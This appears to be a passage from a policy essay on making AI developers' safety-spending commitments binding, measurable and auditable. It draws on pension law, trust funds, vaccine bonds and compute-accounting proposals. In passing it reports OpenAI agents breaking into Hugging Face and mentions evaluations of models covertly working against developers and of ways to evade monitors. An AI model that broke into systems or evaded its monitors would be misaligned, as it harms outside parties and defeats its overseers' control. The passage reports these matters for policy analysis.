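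The unions replied that the limit covered new borrowing, and that the state was only paying overdue operating costs. The majority disagreed because the clause covers liabilities created "in any manner". The constitution also requires the legislature to put each year's spending into a single balanced budget law, and courts can't order the legislature to include an item. Without a referendum, Chapter 78 was therefore a promise to pay subject to each year's appropriation. The ruling decided only whether the state had to put money aside on schedule, not whether retirees had to receive their pensions.

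Justice Albin, joined by the chief justice, argued in dissent that the state had made a binding contract, which the federal Constitution forbids states to impair. The majority answered that state law decides whether a contract exists.

The federal government has no comparable debt limit requiring voter approval. The insurers in *Maine Community Health Options* also sued over losses the formula had already fixed, while New Jersey's employees wanted a court to protect a rising series of future appropriations. The Center for Retirement Research's *Surprising Decision in New Jersey Pension Funding Case* traces the state's debt limit to 1844 and to worries about unchecked speculation and obligations that would fall on later taxpayers. The clause still let the legislature bind itself by putting the schedule to a statewide vote. Illinois, which had its own rising pension schedule, also put off most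 of the cost.

### When the money sits in a fund

In 1982 Congress set up the Nuclear Waste Fund to pay for burying spent fuel from nuclear power stations. Utilities paid a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold, about $750 million a year. In return, the Department of Energy signed contracts to start collecting the fuel by January 31, 1998. The fund had a single purpose, its own income and paying customers who wanted the work done.

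But the department could not spend the fees without an appropriation, and budget rules made one harder to get. The fees came in automatically and reduced the deficit even if they went unspent, while each dollar spent on a repository counted against the limit on annual appropriations. The repository therefore competed for money with other energy and water projects, even though utilities had already paid for it. Nevada opposed the chosen site at Yucca Mountain, the Obama administration moved to abandon it, and Congress has provided no money for the project since fiscal 2010. In 2013 a federal court ordered the department to propose ending the fee, and collection stopped the following year. The fund now holds over $40 billion, mostly in Treasury bonds, and the United States still has no permanent repository for the fuel.

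The utilities' contracts worked better than the fund. When the department missed the 1998 deadline, utilities sued for the cost of storing fuel themselves. By 2023 the government had paid them more than $10 billion. The money came from general taxpayers through the Judgment Fund, because a court ruled in 2002 that the department could not use the waste fund to pay for its breach. Unlike the trusts that hold reactor owners' money for dismantling their plants, the waste fund stayed in the government's accounts, where Congress could leave it unspent.

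Eric Patashnik's *Putting Trust in the US Budget* (2000) helps explain why some funds bind later governments better than others. He studied federal trust funds for pensions, health care, highways, airports and the clean-up of toxic sites. He treats them as attempts to make promises last, usually by tying a particular tax to a particular benefit, and finds that they do shape later budget decisions. Much of their strength is political. Workers who have paid Social Security taxes for decades believe they have earned their pensions, and they can punish politicians who cut them. Superfund, the toxic clean-up fund, had no comparable group of taxpayers to defend it. The industries that paid its special taxes wanted them gone, and Congress let the taxes lapse at the end of 1995 and did not start to restore them until 2021.

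An AI safety fund financed by a levy on developers might resemble Superfund more than Social Security. Developers would want a lower levy, and the main beneficiaries, everyone whom safer AI protects, might hardly know the fund existed. Giving the recipients of the money a contract, or letting an independent board spend it without yearly approval, would address the problem that left the waste fund idle.

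### Borrowing against a pledge

The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) lets Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines in poorer countries, spend money that governments have promised to pay in later years. In 2006 Britain, France, Italy, Norway, Spain and Sweden signed legally binding agreements to pay IFFIm fixed sums over periods of up to 20 years, and other donors joined later. IFFIm sold bonds to investors, starting with a $1 billion issue in November 2006, and passed the proceeds to Gavi. It repays the bondholders with the donors' yearly payments.

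Suppose a government with good credit pledged the extra payments in the running example, which total $18.2 billion and fall due mostly in years four and five. At 4% interest, investors would lend about $16.0 billion against that pledge in year one. A research programme could then train people and build laboratories immediately, while taxpayers still paid on the rising schedule. But the pledged sums would have to be fixed, because investors would lend much less against a share of an R&D budget that might grow by 20% or by 50% a year.

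Borrowing also changes who loses from a default. A vaccine programme might forgive a late payment because it hopes for future grants, but bondholders would not, and a donor that left IFFIm unable to repay them could find its own borrowing more expensive. A parliament could still break the agreements, but the donors' wish to protect their credit makes this less likely. Rating agencies downgraded IFFIm after downgrading France and Britain, its two largest donors, which showed that its credit depends on theirs.

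The agreements allow donors' payments to be reduced in one narrow case, when a country on an agreed list falls into long arrears with the International Monetary Fund. The payments then drop by a small percentage set in advance. This provision partly served an accounting purpose. In 2005 Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, accepted that donors could record the spending when they paid it, so signing the pledges did not immediately add to government debt.

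Front-loading costs interest and fees, so the early spending has to be worth more than the same payments made later. It also removes the chance to adjust payments in light of results. If a government borrowed to fund five years of safety research and the work proved useless after two, taxpayers would still owe the investors. IFFIm does not guarantee that donors spend more in total. A ministry with a fixed aid budget, as Britain had for some years under its statutory aid target, may take each year's payment out of other aid.

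### Should a legislature be able to bind the next one?

A law that forbids its own repeal goes further than any of these devices. Lawyers call this entrenchment. Posner and Vermeule's example is a law that bans bicycles in a park and requires a two-thirds majority to lift the ban. A later simple majority could repeal that requirement and then the ban, unless the requirement also applies to its own repeal.

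Lawmakers could get round an entrenched law without changing its text. Posner and Vermeule suggest that lawmakers bound by an entrenched bicycle law might order the police to ignore cyclists, or declare that two-wheelers made after 1900 are not bicycles. Similarly, a legislature that could not lower an entrenched safety budget could count ordinary computing research as safety spending. Posner and Vermeule think courts can deal with such evasion as they do under tax law, but take no position on whether courts should strike down a later law that violates an entrenched one.

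The legal scholars McGinnis and Rappaport object that entrenchment amends the constitution without going through the amendment process. In a passage quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), they reason that a rule stopping later legislatures from raising taxes would work exactly like a constitutional ban on tax increases. The US Constitution can be amended only under Article V, which normally requires two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states, so in their view an ordinary majority should not be able to achieve the same result alone.

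Posner and Vermeule reply that legislatures already control the future in ways that nobody considers illegitimate. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date even if a later legislature would have kept it. Breaking a government contract costs a later legislature money, and repealing an entrenched law would require it to find a larger majority. An objection based on the right of today's majority to rule would also count against having a constitution at all. As an example, they describe a government that wants to convince foreign adversaries it will stay strong. It might station troops abroad, because withdrawing them would be politically damaging. A large military budget that only a two-thirds vote could cut would send the same signal, and later majorities might prefer it.

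This reply is persuasive about the value of commitment, but less so about who should have the power to bind successors. Under the bicycle law, 51% of legislators can impose a rule that 65% of their successors cannot remove. Posner and Vermeule expect Congress to use entrenchment only when there is a strong consensus, because Congress will often be binding itself. A majority that has just lost an election lacks that reason for restraint. In later work, McGinnis and Rappaport favoured symmetry on principle, so that a law needing two-thirds to repeal would also need two-thirds to pass. That would rule out the worst abuse, though a broad majority could still be wrong about what safety research will need in ten years. Posner and Vermeule accept that entrenchment would keep later legislators from acting on new information, and they would weigh that loss case by case.

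The line where entrenchment begins is also unclear. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) observes that special hearings, restricted debating times and supermajority votes can all obstruct a later majority, and that even opponents of entrenchment would accept some of them. Levinson and Sachs (2015) question why courts police formal entrenchment when politicians can achieve similar ends by redrawing districts or changing who may vote. Mild forms of entrenchment are already common. Congress can override the National Emergencies Act by a simple majority, but only in a law that refers to it by name. A similar clause would protect a spending schedule from accidental or disguised repeal. The Gramm-Rudman Act of 1985, which set yearly caps on the federal deficit, had no such protection, and Congress raised the caps several times.

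Back-loading makes the democratic objection stronger. New Jersey's legislators of 2011 could take credit for rescuing the pension funds while leaving most of the cost to their successors. A legislature has a better claim to bind its successors if it pays at least as large a share as it asks of them.

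## Defining, measuring and checking safety spending

A developer that promises to spend a percentage of its budget on its own safety work also measures that spending, so it can reach the percentage without spending more. It can count more kinds of work as safety, shrink the budget it measures against, or choose a convenient date for the measurement. A payment to an outside recipient is easier to check, because a university promised $50 million can see whether the money has arrived.

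### One budget, three percentages

Suppose the developer in the running example spends $0.5 billion in year one on alignment research, which is aimed at making models pursue the goals their developers intend. It also spends $0.7 billion protecting its models from theft and $1.3 billion monitoring how customers use its products. All three amounts grow in line with its $10 billion R&D budget.

| What counts as safety | Year one ($bn) | Share of R&D budget | Year five ($bn) |
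|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only | 0.5 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Alignment research and security | 1.2 | 12% | 6.1 |
| Alignment research, security and product monitoring | 2.5 | 25% | 12.7 |

If the developer counts only alignment research as safety spending in year one and gradually includes other work, it can report every promised increase while spending the same share on each activity as before. In year five it would report the full $12.7 billion without spending the extra $10.1 billion that the promise was supposed to bring. It would also avoid the damage to its reputation from openly breaking the promise, because it could say it had spent the money.

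There is a case for wider definitions that count security and monitoring as safety spending. Thieves who steal a model can remove its safeguards, and monitoring can catch a customer who is using a model to plan an attack. But a developer has commercial reasons to pay for both anyway. A commitment that set a separate minimum for each activity would let the developer count every activity without using spending on one to make up for a shortfall in another.

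The base is just as flexible. If the developer moved $4 billion of chip rental from its R&D budget to an infrastructure account, the same $0.5 billion of alignment research would rise from 5% to 8.3% of R&D. Product monitoring is usually an operating cost, so counting it as safety spending without adding it to the base also inflates the percentage. Including the $1.3 billion in both safety spending and the base lowers the 25% to 22%.

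If a developer promises a share of its compute to safety, the base could be the compute it owns or the compute it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates use at five large developers and notes that some of them mainly rent capacity from other companies. A share of owned chips could be a small promise for a company that rents most of its compute. The public can use outside estimates like these to roughly check the base, but not how much of it goes to safety.

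The choice of which year's budget to use as the base for a commitment matters because budgets grow. A quarter of the example developer's year-one budget is $2.5 billion, which is less than 5% of its year-five budget. OpenAI's 2023 pledge also used a fixed base. A developer can also choose when to measure its safety spending. If safety work takes 3% of compute for 48 weeks of the year and 25% for the other four, the yearly average is 4.7%, but a report covering only one of those four weeks would show 25%.

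### Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20%

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of its own safety share in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, and the figure was 12% for research done by AI.

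Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and for that reason calls its figures conservative. The rule covers only equal cases, so someone still has to judge whether each project advances safety or capability more. Under this rule, a project that mainly improves safety presumably counts entirely as safety work, even if it also makes models somewhat more capable.

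Anthropic also says compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on human expertise (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). If compute makes up 80% of a developer's research spending and staff the other 20%, safety work that uses 6% of the compute and 15% of the staff budget accounts for 7.8% of total research spending. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures, including the capital share of AI R&D spending, which would help outsiders make this calculation.

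A single week is weak evidence of a trend. A large training run could temporarily lower the safety share even if the safety teams changed nothing. Anthropic acknowledges that developers have no standard method for measuring this share, so another company's 6% might cover different work.

Soon after the figure was published, a Bloomberg article changed its meaning. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Ghaffary had replaced safety work with monitoring, and research compute with computing resources in general. If research used two-thirds of all compute, 6% of research compute would be 4% of the total.

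In August 2026, OpenAI published the compute cost of a monitoring system it had introduced for its riskiest work after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. According to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI says it will not bill customers for this.

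Anthropic estimated the share of research compute that went to safety work, whereas OpenAI reported how much compute monitoring added to particular work. A company could report both numbers at once, so they don't show that OpenAI devotes over three times as much of its compute to safety as Anthropic does. If a project uses 100 units of compute and monitoring adds 20, monitoring takes 20 of 120 units, or 16.7%. If the system covers only a tenth of a company's compute, monitoring takes about 2% of the total.

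If a commitment is based on an overhead figure, the required spending grows automatically with the risky work it covers, and nobody has to decide whether a research project is really about safety. But the developer decides which work is risky enough to monitor, and the overhead falls when monitoring becomes more efficient. If engineers halved the cost of the monitor without making it less accurate, the overhead would drop from 20% to 10% with no loss of safety. A developer bound to spend 20% would have to find something else to buy, which might be better monitoring or might be waste.

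### Why safety and capability are hard to separate

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety research from capability research. Companies know more about their own projects than a regulator does, and most research will probably combine safety and capability work. For example, researchers developed the method of training models on human ratings of their answers partly to make models follow people's intentions, but it also helped turn language models into commercial chatbots.

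Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, define the term for a rule that would limit capability research. They want a definition that slows AI progress when regulators restrict the activities it covers, still works when companies relabel their projects, and is simple enough for experts to apply consistently. Classifying everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three requirements, but would also leave the company no compute for safety research. So they allow exceptions, but would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss work that speeds up AI.

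The same caution would make a safety spending promise harder to satisfy with doubtful projects. But a developer that gets no credit for a useful project with some capability benefits may replace it with a less useful one that is easier to classify. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is sensible for slowing AI development, but a safety budget measured this way could leave out theoretical work and much of what safety staff do.

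*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. A tool that finds hidden deception in models but also speeds up training a little would probably count as safety under Anthropic's rule and as capability under Dean and Larsen's. In Gan's model, a regulator's mistakes were most harmful when there was this kind of overlap.

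### Enforcing a floor through publication

The AI Futures Project proposes a way to enforce a minimum safety share without drawing this line precisely. Companies would have to publish the work they do on the reserved compute, or donate the compute to outside AI safety nonprofits. A company that used its reserved compute for capability research would pay the whole cost, but publishing the work would share the benefits with its competitors. Outsiders could also spot the most flagrant violations.

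The floor would start low, such as at 5% of compute, so little would be lost even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability research. By default, companies would publish all results and code, with exceptions approved in advance, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure companies published any capability advance. Regulators would adjust these rules until the compute seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, then raise the floor to perhaps 25%.

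The incentive is weaker than it first appears. A binding floor makes the company spend the compute either way, so the cost of that compute is no longer a reason to avoid capability research. If a published capability improvement would still earn the company $50 million after rivals copied it, and a safety result would earn nothing, the company would prefer the capability project. Regulators would therefore still need to review what the company published, even though publication removes most of a capability project's competitive advantage.

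The AI Futures Project gives an example in which 70% of compute goes to outside customers, 25% to safety and 5% to capability research. It assumes that the published safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute devoted to capability research would, which doubles the effective capability share to 10%.

Publication can also make the safety work worse. A company that has to publish its experiments may not want to run them on its newest models or production code, so researchers could end up studying less realistic systems. Some results may be dangerous to release, such as a reliable way to evade a monitor. Records from routine monitoring are also hard to publish because they contain customers' conversations and employees' work. A 25% promise that included monitoring would need another way to check that spending.

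Under an alternative that the AI Futures Project considers competitive with its own proposal, companies would keep their safety research private, and outside auditors would verify that the reserved compute went to safety. The auditors would also estimate how much a company would gain by using any capability insights from that research in its best models, and regulators would adjust the floor accordingly. Researchers could then work on production systems, but the auditors would have to estimate the value of discoveries the company has not yet used, relying on company staff with an interest in a low estimate. A commitment could use both methods. Publication seems better suited to research that rivals can read without much harm, and private auditing to work on a company's most sensitive systems.

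### What compute records could show

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier for governments to regulate than data or algorithms, partly because it can be measured, reported and verified. But an auditor cannot work out what a data centre's chips are running just by counting how many are in use.

Dean and Larsen propose that each company keep a database of all its computing jobs. For a research job, the company would record who owned it, which type of chips it used and for how many hours, and its code and datasets. It would also identify any agent that started the job and any further jobs it launched. For a job in which a model answers requests, the company would record the model, the amount of text and whether the results fed into training. It would keep transcripts except where it had agreed not to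 retain the customer's data, so auditors could not read everything.

AI systems and people would then classify the jobs. Because chips differ in speed, the company would convert their hours to a common unit before adding them up. Dean and Larsen give this example of the result:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19% |
| Serving customers, later used for training | 2% |
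| Idle | 7% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| R&D with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |

Even this disclosure supports several headline figures. The last category is 4% of all compute but 6% of R&D compute, and adding the misuse classifiers brings it to 8% of all compute. Readers can calculate each figure because the disclosure gives the whole allocation rather than a single percentage.

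Companies might publish such a disclosure every two weeks, together with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the category with minimal capability effects. They would choose the projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, 30 independent draws would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45%. To catch the error, readers would also have to recognise it from the description.

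Dean and Larsen want a third-party auditor to verify each disclosure, and want companies to face legal consequences for misreporting. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They don't think their basic method could withstand strong pressure to cheat. For example, a company could do capability research on outside compute, which would also shrink the base and raise its reported safety share. They believe further auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, the possible error is larger than the 4% in their example. An audit good enough to verify a large slowdown might therefore still be too coarse to check a 5% safety floor.

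### What evaluators may inspect

In September 2026, Anthropic said it planned to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the share of compute used for safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

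OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, and the newsletter writer Zvi describes their terms:

| Organisation | What it will assess | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results | Samples of model versions, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
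| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The evaluators have considerable access to material that outsiders rarely see. Zvi welcomes this but says it falls well short of what Altman pledged. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so an evaluator could finish its work without learning whether the company had kept any promise to spend a set share on safety.

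OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argue that this arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

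METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also reviewed Anthropic's research under a separate arrangement. It used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees to estimate that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check.

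That defence would be weaker for a spending commitment. A rival would learn very little about how to train a better model from the total safety share, and Anthropic has already published an estimate of its own share. An evaluator could inspect the private records and publish the total, the definitions and its estimate of the error, without naming individual projects.

### Spending that replaces other spending

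An accurate audit can show that a developer spent 25% of its budget on safety, but not what it would have spent without the promise. The promised money adds little if it only replaces spending that would have happened anyway, which is called displacement. Displacement can matter a lot even when the law requires the money to be additional, as Germany's infrastructure fund shows.

In March 2025, Germany changed its constitution to let the government borrow up to €500 billion, outside its normal debt limit, for a fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality. The federal government's share was supposed to finance additional investment. A year later, the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, found that the fund had borrowed about €24.3 billion in 2025, while federal investment had risen by only about €1.3 billion from 2024. On that measure, about 5% of the borrowing paid for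 additional investment.

The finance ministry rejected the criticism, saying the investment met the legal requirement. Under the law, investment counts as additional if the government plans to spend at least 10% of its core budget on investment, after certain adjustments. A government that already invests more than that can move projects from its core budget into the fund, spend the freed money on something else, and still pass the test. Both sides could be right, because ifo was measuring how much investment had increased, while the ministry was checking whether the budget complied with the law.

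The 95% figure also depends on using 2024 as the comparison. If investment would have fallen by €10 billion without the fund, the fund added €11.3 billion, or 47% of what it borrowed. Parliament didn't pass the 2025 budget until September, which left little time to start new projects, so later years will be a fairer test.

A developer's safety promise needs a similar comparison. In year three of the running example, the promise is supposed to add $2.25 billion. If the developer moves $1 billion of existing product testing into the safety budget, the promise adds only $1.25 billion. Outsiders could detect this if the developer published several years of spending by category before the promise began and kept the same categories afterwards. They would still have to estimate how much its safety spending would have grown without the promise. A developer could also delay some safety work before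 making the promise so that the later increase looks larger.

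## Triggers, escape clauses and revision

The example developer's safety share rises on fixed dates, whatever happens to its models or its business. The increases would come late if its models improved twice as fast as expected, and they would still be due if it ran short of cash. It could instead tie each increase to its own growth or to the capability of its models, and it could set out in advance when it may pay less.

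### Dates, money and capability

| Trigger | What it follows | Who measures it | How a payer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The calendar | Anyone | Reopen the schedule before a large step |
| Revenue or budget | Ability to pay | Accountants and auditors | Move income or costs to an affiliate or another year |
| Capability | Danger, roughly | The developer or an outside tester | Leave the best model untested, or hide what it can do |

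Suppose the developer writes three versions of its promise, each of which raises the safety share from 5% to 25% in five years if everything goes to plan. The first raises the share on set dates. The second raises it each time the R&D budget first reaches the next level in the original plan ($15 billion, $22.5 billion and so on). The third adds five percentage points for every 15-point rise in a capability index that normally rises by 15 points a year.

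If the index rises by 30 points a year instead, the capability version reaches 25% in year three, when the date version is still at 15%. If it rises by 7.5 points a year, the capability version is at 10% in year three and doesn't reach 25% until year nine. Neither change affects the budget version unless sales change too. If the R&D budget grows by 20% a year instead of 50%, the budget version is still at 10% in year five and pays $5.6 billion in total, compared with $12.5 billion for the date version.

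A budget trigger is the easiest to honour in a bad year. But it can fail to respond to the danger if a developer keeps its strongest model for internal research, where the model earns no revenue.

Developers already use capability triggers for safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found them in every policy it studied in 2024, for abilities such as helping to build biological weapons or automating AI research. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes one such tripwire, a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer that can't keep such advice from determined users, and the model from thieves, should not deploy or even store the model. A spending trigger has to come well before a tripwire like this, because researchers need time to develop safeguards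 with the money.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes thresholds for the automation of AI research. Beyond them, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. It takes little compute to calculate, but it doesn't capture abilities that a model gains in later training. The AI Futures Project's floor, which would rise from 5% to perhaps 25%, relies on regulators' judgment instead of a measurement.

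Companies usually want high test scores, but a capability trigger gives them a reason to score lower, because a higher score increases what they must spend. A company could delay the test, submit a weaker version of its model, or train separate models for mathematics and programming that each stay below the threshold. It could also train a strong model on computers that no auditor monitors. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can get round almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

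A developer could combine the triggers by paying the higher of the share due by date and the share due by capability. Faster progress would then bring the spending forward, but slower progress or a hidden test score could not delay it past the scheduled date. The drawback is that a developer whose models stop improving would pay for more safety work than it needs.

### The proposal for 25% by 205 points

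ptd (2026) proposed a capability trigger in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, posted on the forum LessWrong on November 19, 2026. Developers would commit to spending 25% of their compute on safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and progressively more beyond that. ptd would also accept government pressure on companies to do this.

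Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. In the original method, Epoch gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, and chooses them so that

$$\text{score}\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

fits the results as closely as possible. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other results link them. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.

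OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, and the best score has lately risen by 14 to 16 points a year. The table shows when the best score would reach 205 at that rate and others.

| Growth | Points a year | Best model reaches 205 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the recent rate | 7–8 | June 2031 to February 2032 |
| Recent rate | 14–16 | January to May 2029 |
| Double the recent rate | 28–32 | November 2027 to January 2028 |

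The faster rate is a serious possibility. In November 2026 METR reported on how quickly AI is accelerating AI research. According to thezvi's *AI #194*, many people then shortened their forecasts, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 in his baseline scenario. thezvi thinks some of them overreacted and tells readers to also prepare for a world that still looks mostly normal in 2029. A developer can't choose one date that suits both cases, which is a good argument for a capability trigger.

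ptd takes the 25% from nuclear power, where the lower estimates put 20–30% of a plant's capital cost into safety. But a share of construction costs is not a share of compute, and what nuclear plants spend doesn't show what AI developers ought to spend. A developer that needed mostly researchers and secure buildings could meet the 25% and still underfund safety.

The figure of 205 comes from comparing two disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, at $700 billion, and the damage from the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, at $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time was GPT-6 Astra, which ptd lists at 169 ECI points. A rise of five points used to go with a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, and ptd assumes that each five-point rise also doubles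 the danger. Chernobyl did 117 to 233 times as much damage as the hack, which is 6.9 to 7.9 doublings, or 34 to 39 points. Adding these to 169 gives 203 to 208.

ptd calls the assumption about doubling heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the result depends on it almost entirely. If danger doubled every 2.5 points, the same reasoning would give a threshold of 186 to 189, which the best models would reach around the start of 2028 at recent rates. If it doubled every ten points, the threshold would be 238 to 248, and they would reach it in 2031 or 2032. The starting point is also a single attack, whose cost depended on how much money the exchange held as well as on what the best model could do.

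The index was built to compare models and is a rough guide to what they can do outside a test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts of task length based on ECI scores greatly overestimate what models can do in real research. If he is right, models might reach a threshold of 205 before they pose the danger ptd has in mind. But a single score can also hide a dangerous strength in one field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering.

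Lee's overall score for Astra is 166, so Astra has now been scored at 166, 167 and 169. The three-point spread equals about ten weeks of progress at recent rates. Epoch has also changed its method, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) reports that the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The change helps researchers but complicates a contract, which would need to state whose model counts, which version of the index applies, and whether 205 means the central estimate or the bottom of its range.

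A contract would also need to name a substitute in case Epoch stopped publishing the index. Lenders learned this from LIBOR, an interest rate on which banks had based trillions of dollars of loans. When regulators decided to retire it, many contracts had no workable replacement, and in 2022 the US Congress had to pass a law supplying one.

Timing is a bigger problem than measurement. ptd cites an estimate that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would score 210. The best models would get there four months after reaching 205 if they gained 15 points a year, or two months after if they gained 30. Hardly any research funded at 205 would finish in time. ptd concedes that asking for 25% so late looks like "a bad joke" beside plans that limit research compute to under 20%, but thinks that companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent for a more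 sophisticated pause.

Those plans also restrict capability research, which ptd's floor does not. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and they think even that would probably not be enough. In their illustration of a slowdown, capability work falls from 64% of compute to about 20%, while safety research and misuse classifiers together rise from 8% to 22%. A developer could reach ptd's 25% floor by taking compute from customers, without slowing capability research at all.

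A gradual version would set the precedent sooner. A developer that now devotes 6% of its compute to safety could add half a percentage point for every point the index rises. The share would reach 10% at 175, probably in spring 2027, and 25% at 205. The developer would also have less reason to hide a score of 205, because the last point would commit another 0.5% of its compute to safety instead of another 19%.

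### A minimum with some discretion

Whatever trigger it uses, a developer will sometimes have a good reason to spend a different amount from the one it committed to, and sometimes only an excuse. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied this problem for a person who will learn something about her needs before she divides her money between spending and saving. She wants to restrict her later choices because she expects to be tempted to overspend, but she also wants to respond to what she learns, and nobody else can check how great her need is.

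Amador and colleagues model a person who would like in advance to maximise $\theta U(c)+W(k)$, where $c$ is spending now, $k$ is saving and $\theta$ is how much she needs the money now. When the time comes, she is tempted to spend more and maximises $\theta U(c)+\beta W(k)$, with $\beta$ below 1. A tempted person with need $\theta$ therefore behaves like an untempted person with the larger need $\theta/\beta$. They prove that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving. Under a condition on how needs vary, the best rule consists only of that minimum, and she is free to choose any level of saving above it.

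A simpler example with the same logic shows why. Suppose a developer's best safety share in a given year is equally likely to be anything from 10% to 30%. The chief executive learns the best share but can't prove it to anyone, and always wants to spend six percentage points less. The harm equals the square of the gap between the actual and best shares, so a six-point gap counts as 36.

| Rule | Safety share | Average harm |
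|---|---|---|
| Free hand | Always six points too low | 36 |
| Rigid plan | 20% every year | 33 |
| Minimum of 16% | 16%, or more if the best share is above 22% | 22 |

The rigid plan ignores what the chief executive knows. With a free hand, the chief executive can use that knowledge but gives in to the temptation to underspend every year. The minimum prevents the worst underspending and still lets the share rise in a year that needs more. It works best at 16% because the best shares in the years when it applies range from 10% to 22% and average 16%. A board that cannot agree on the rigid plan's 20% may also be able to agree on this lower figure.

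The best minimum rises by one point for each extra point of temptation the chief executive faces. At ten points of temptation, the minimum reaches 20% and leaves no useful discretion. The minimum fixes only the total, so the developer can still move money between safety projects as it learns more. Gan's results mostly support fixing the total early.

### When an exit helps

Suppose that in one year out of twenty the company runs short of cash, and the best share falls to 6%. The 16% minimum would then cause a harm of 100. An escape clause could remove this harm, but not if the chief executive decides when it applies. He would declare a cash crisis whenever the minimum was inconvenient, so the rule would no longer constrain him.

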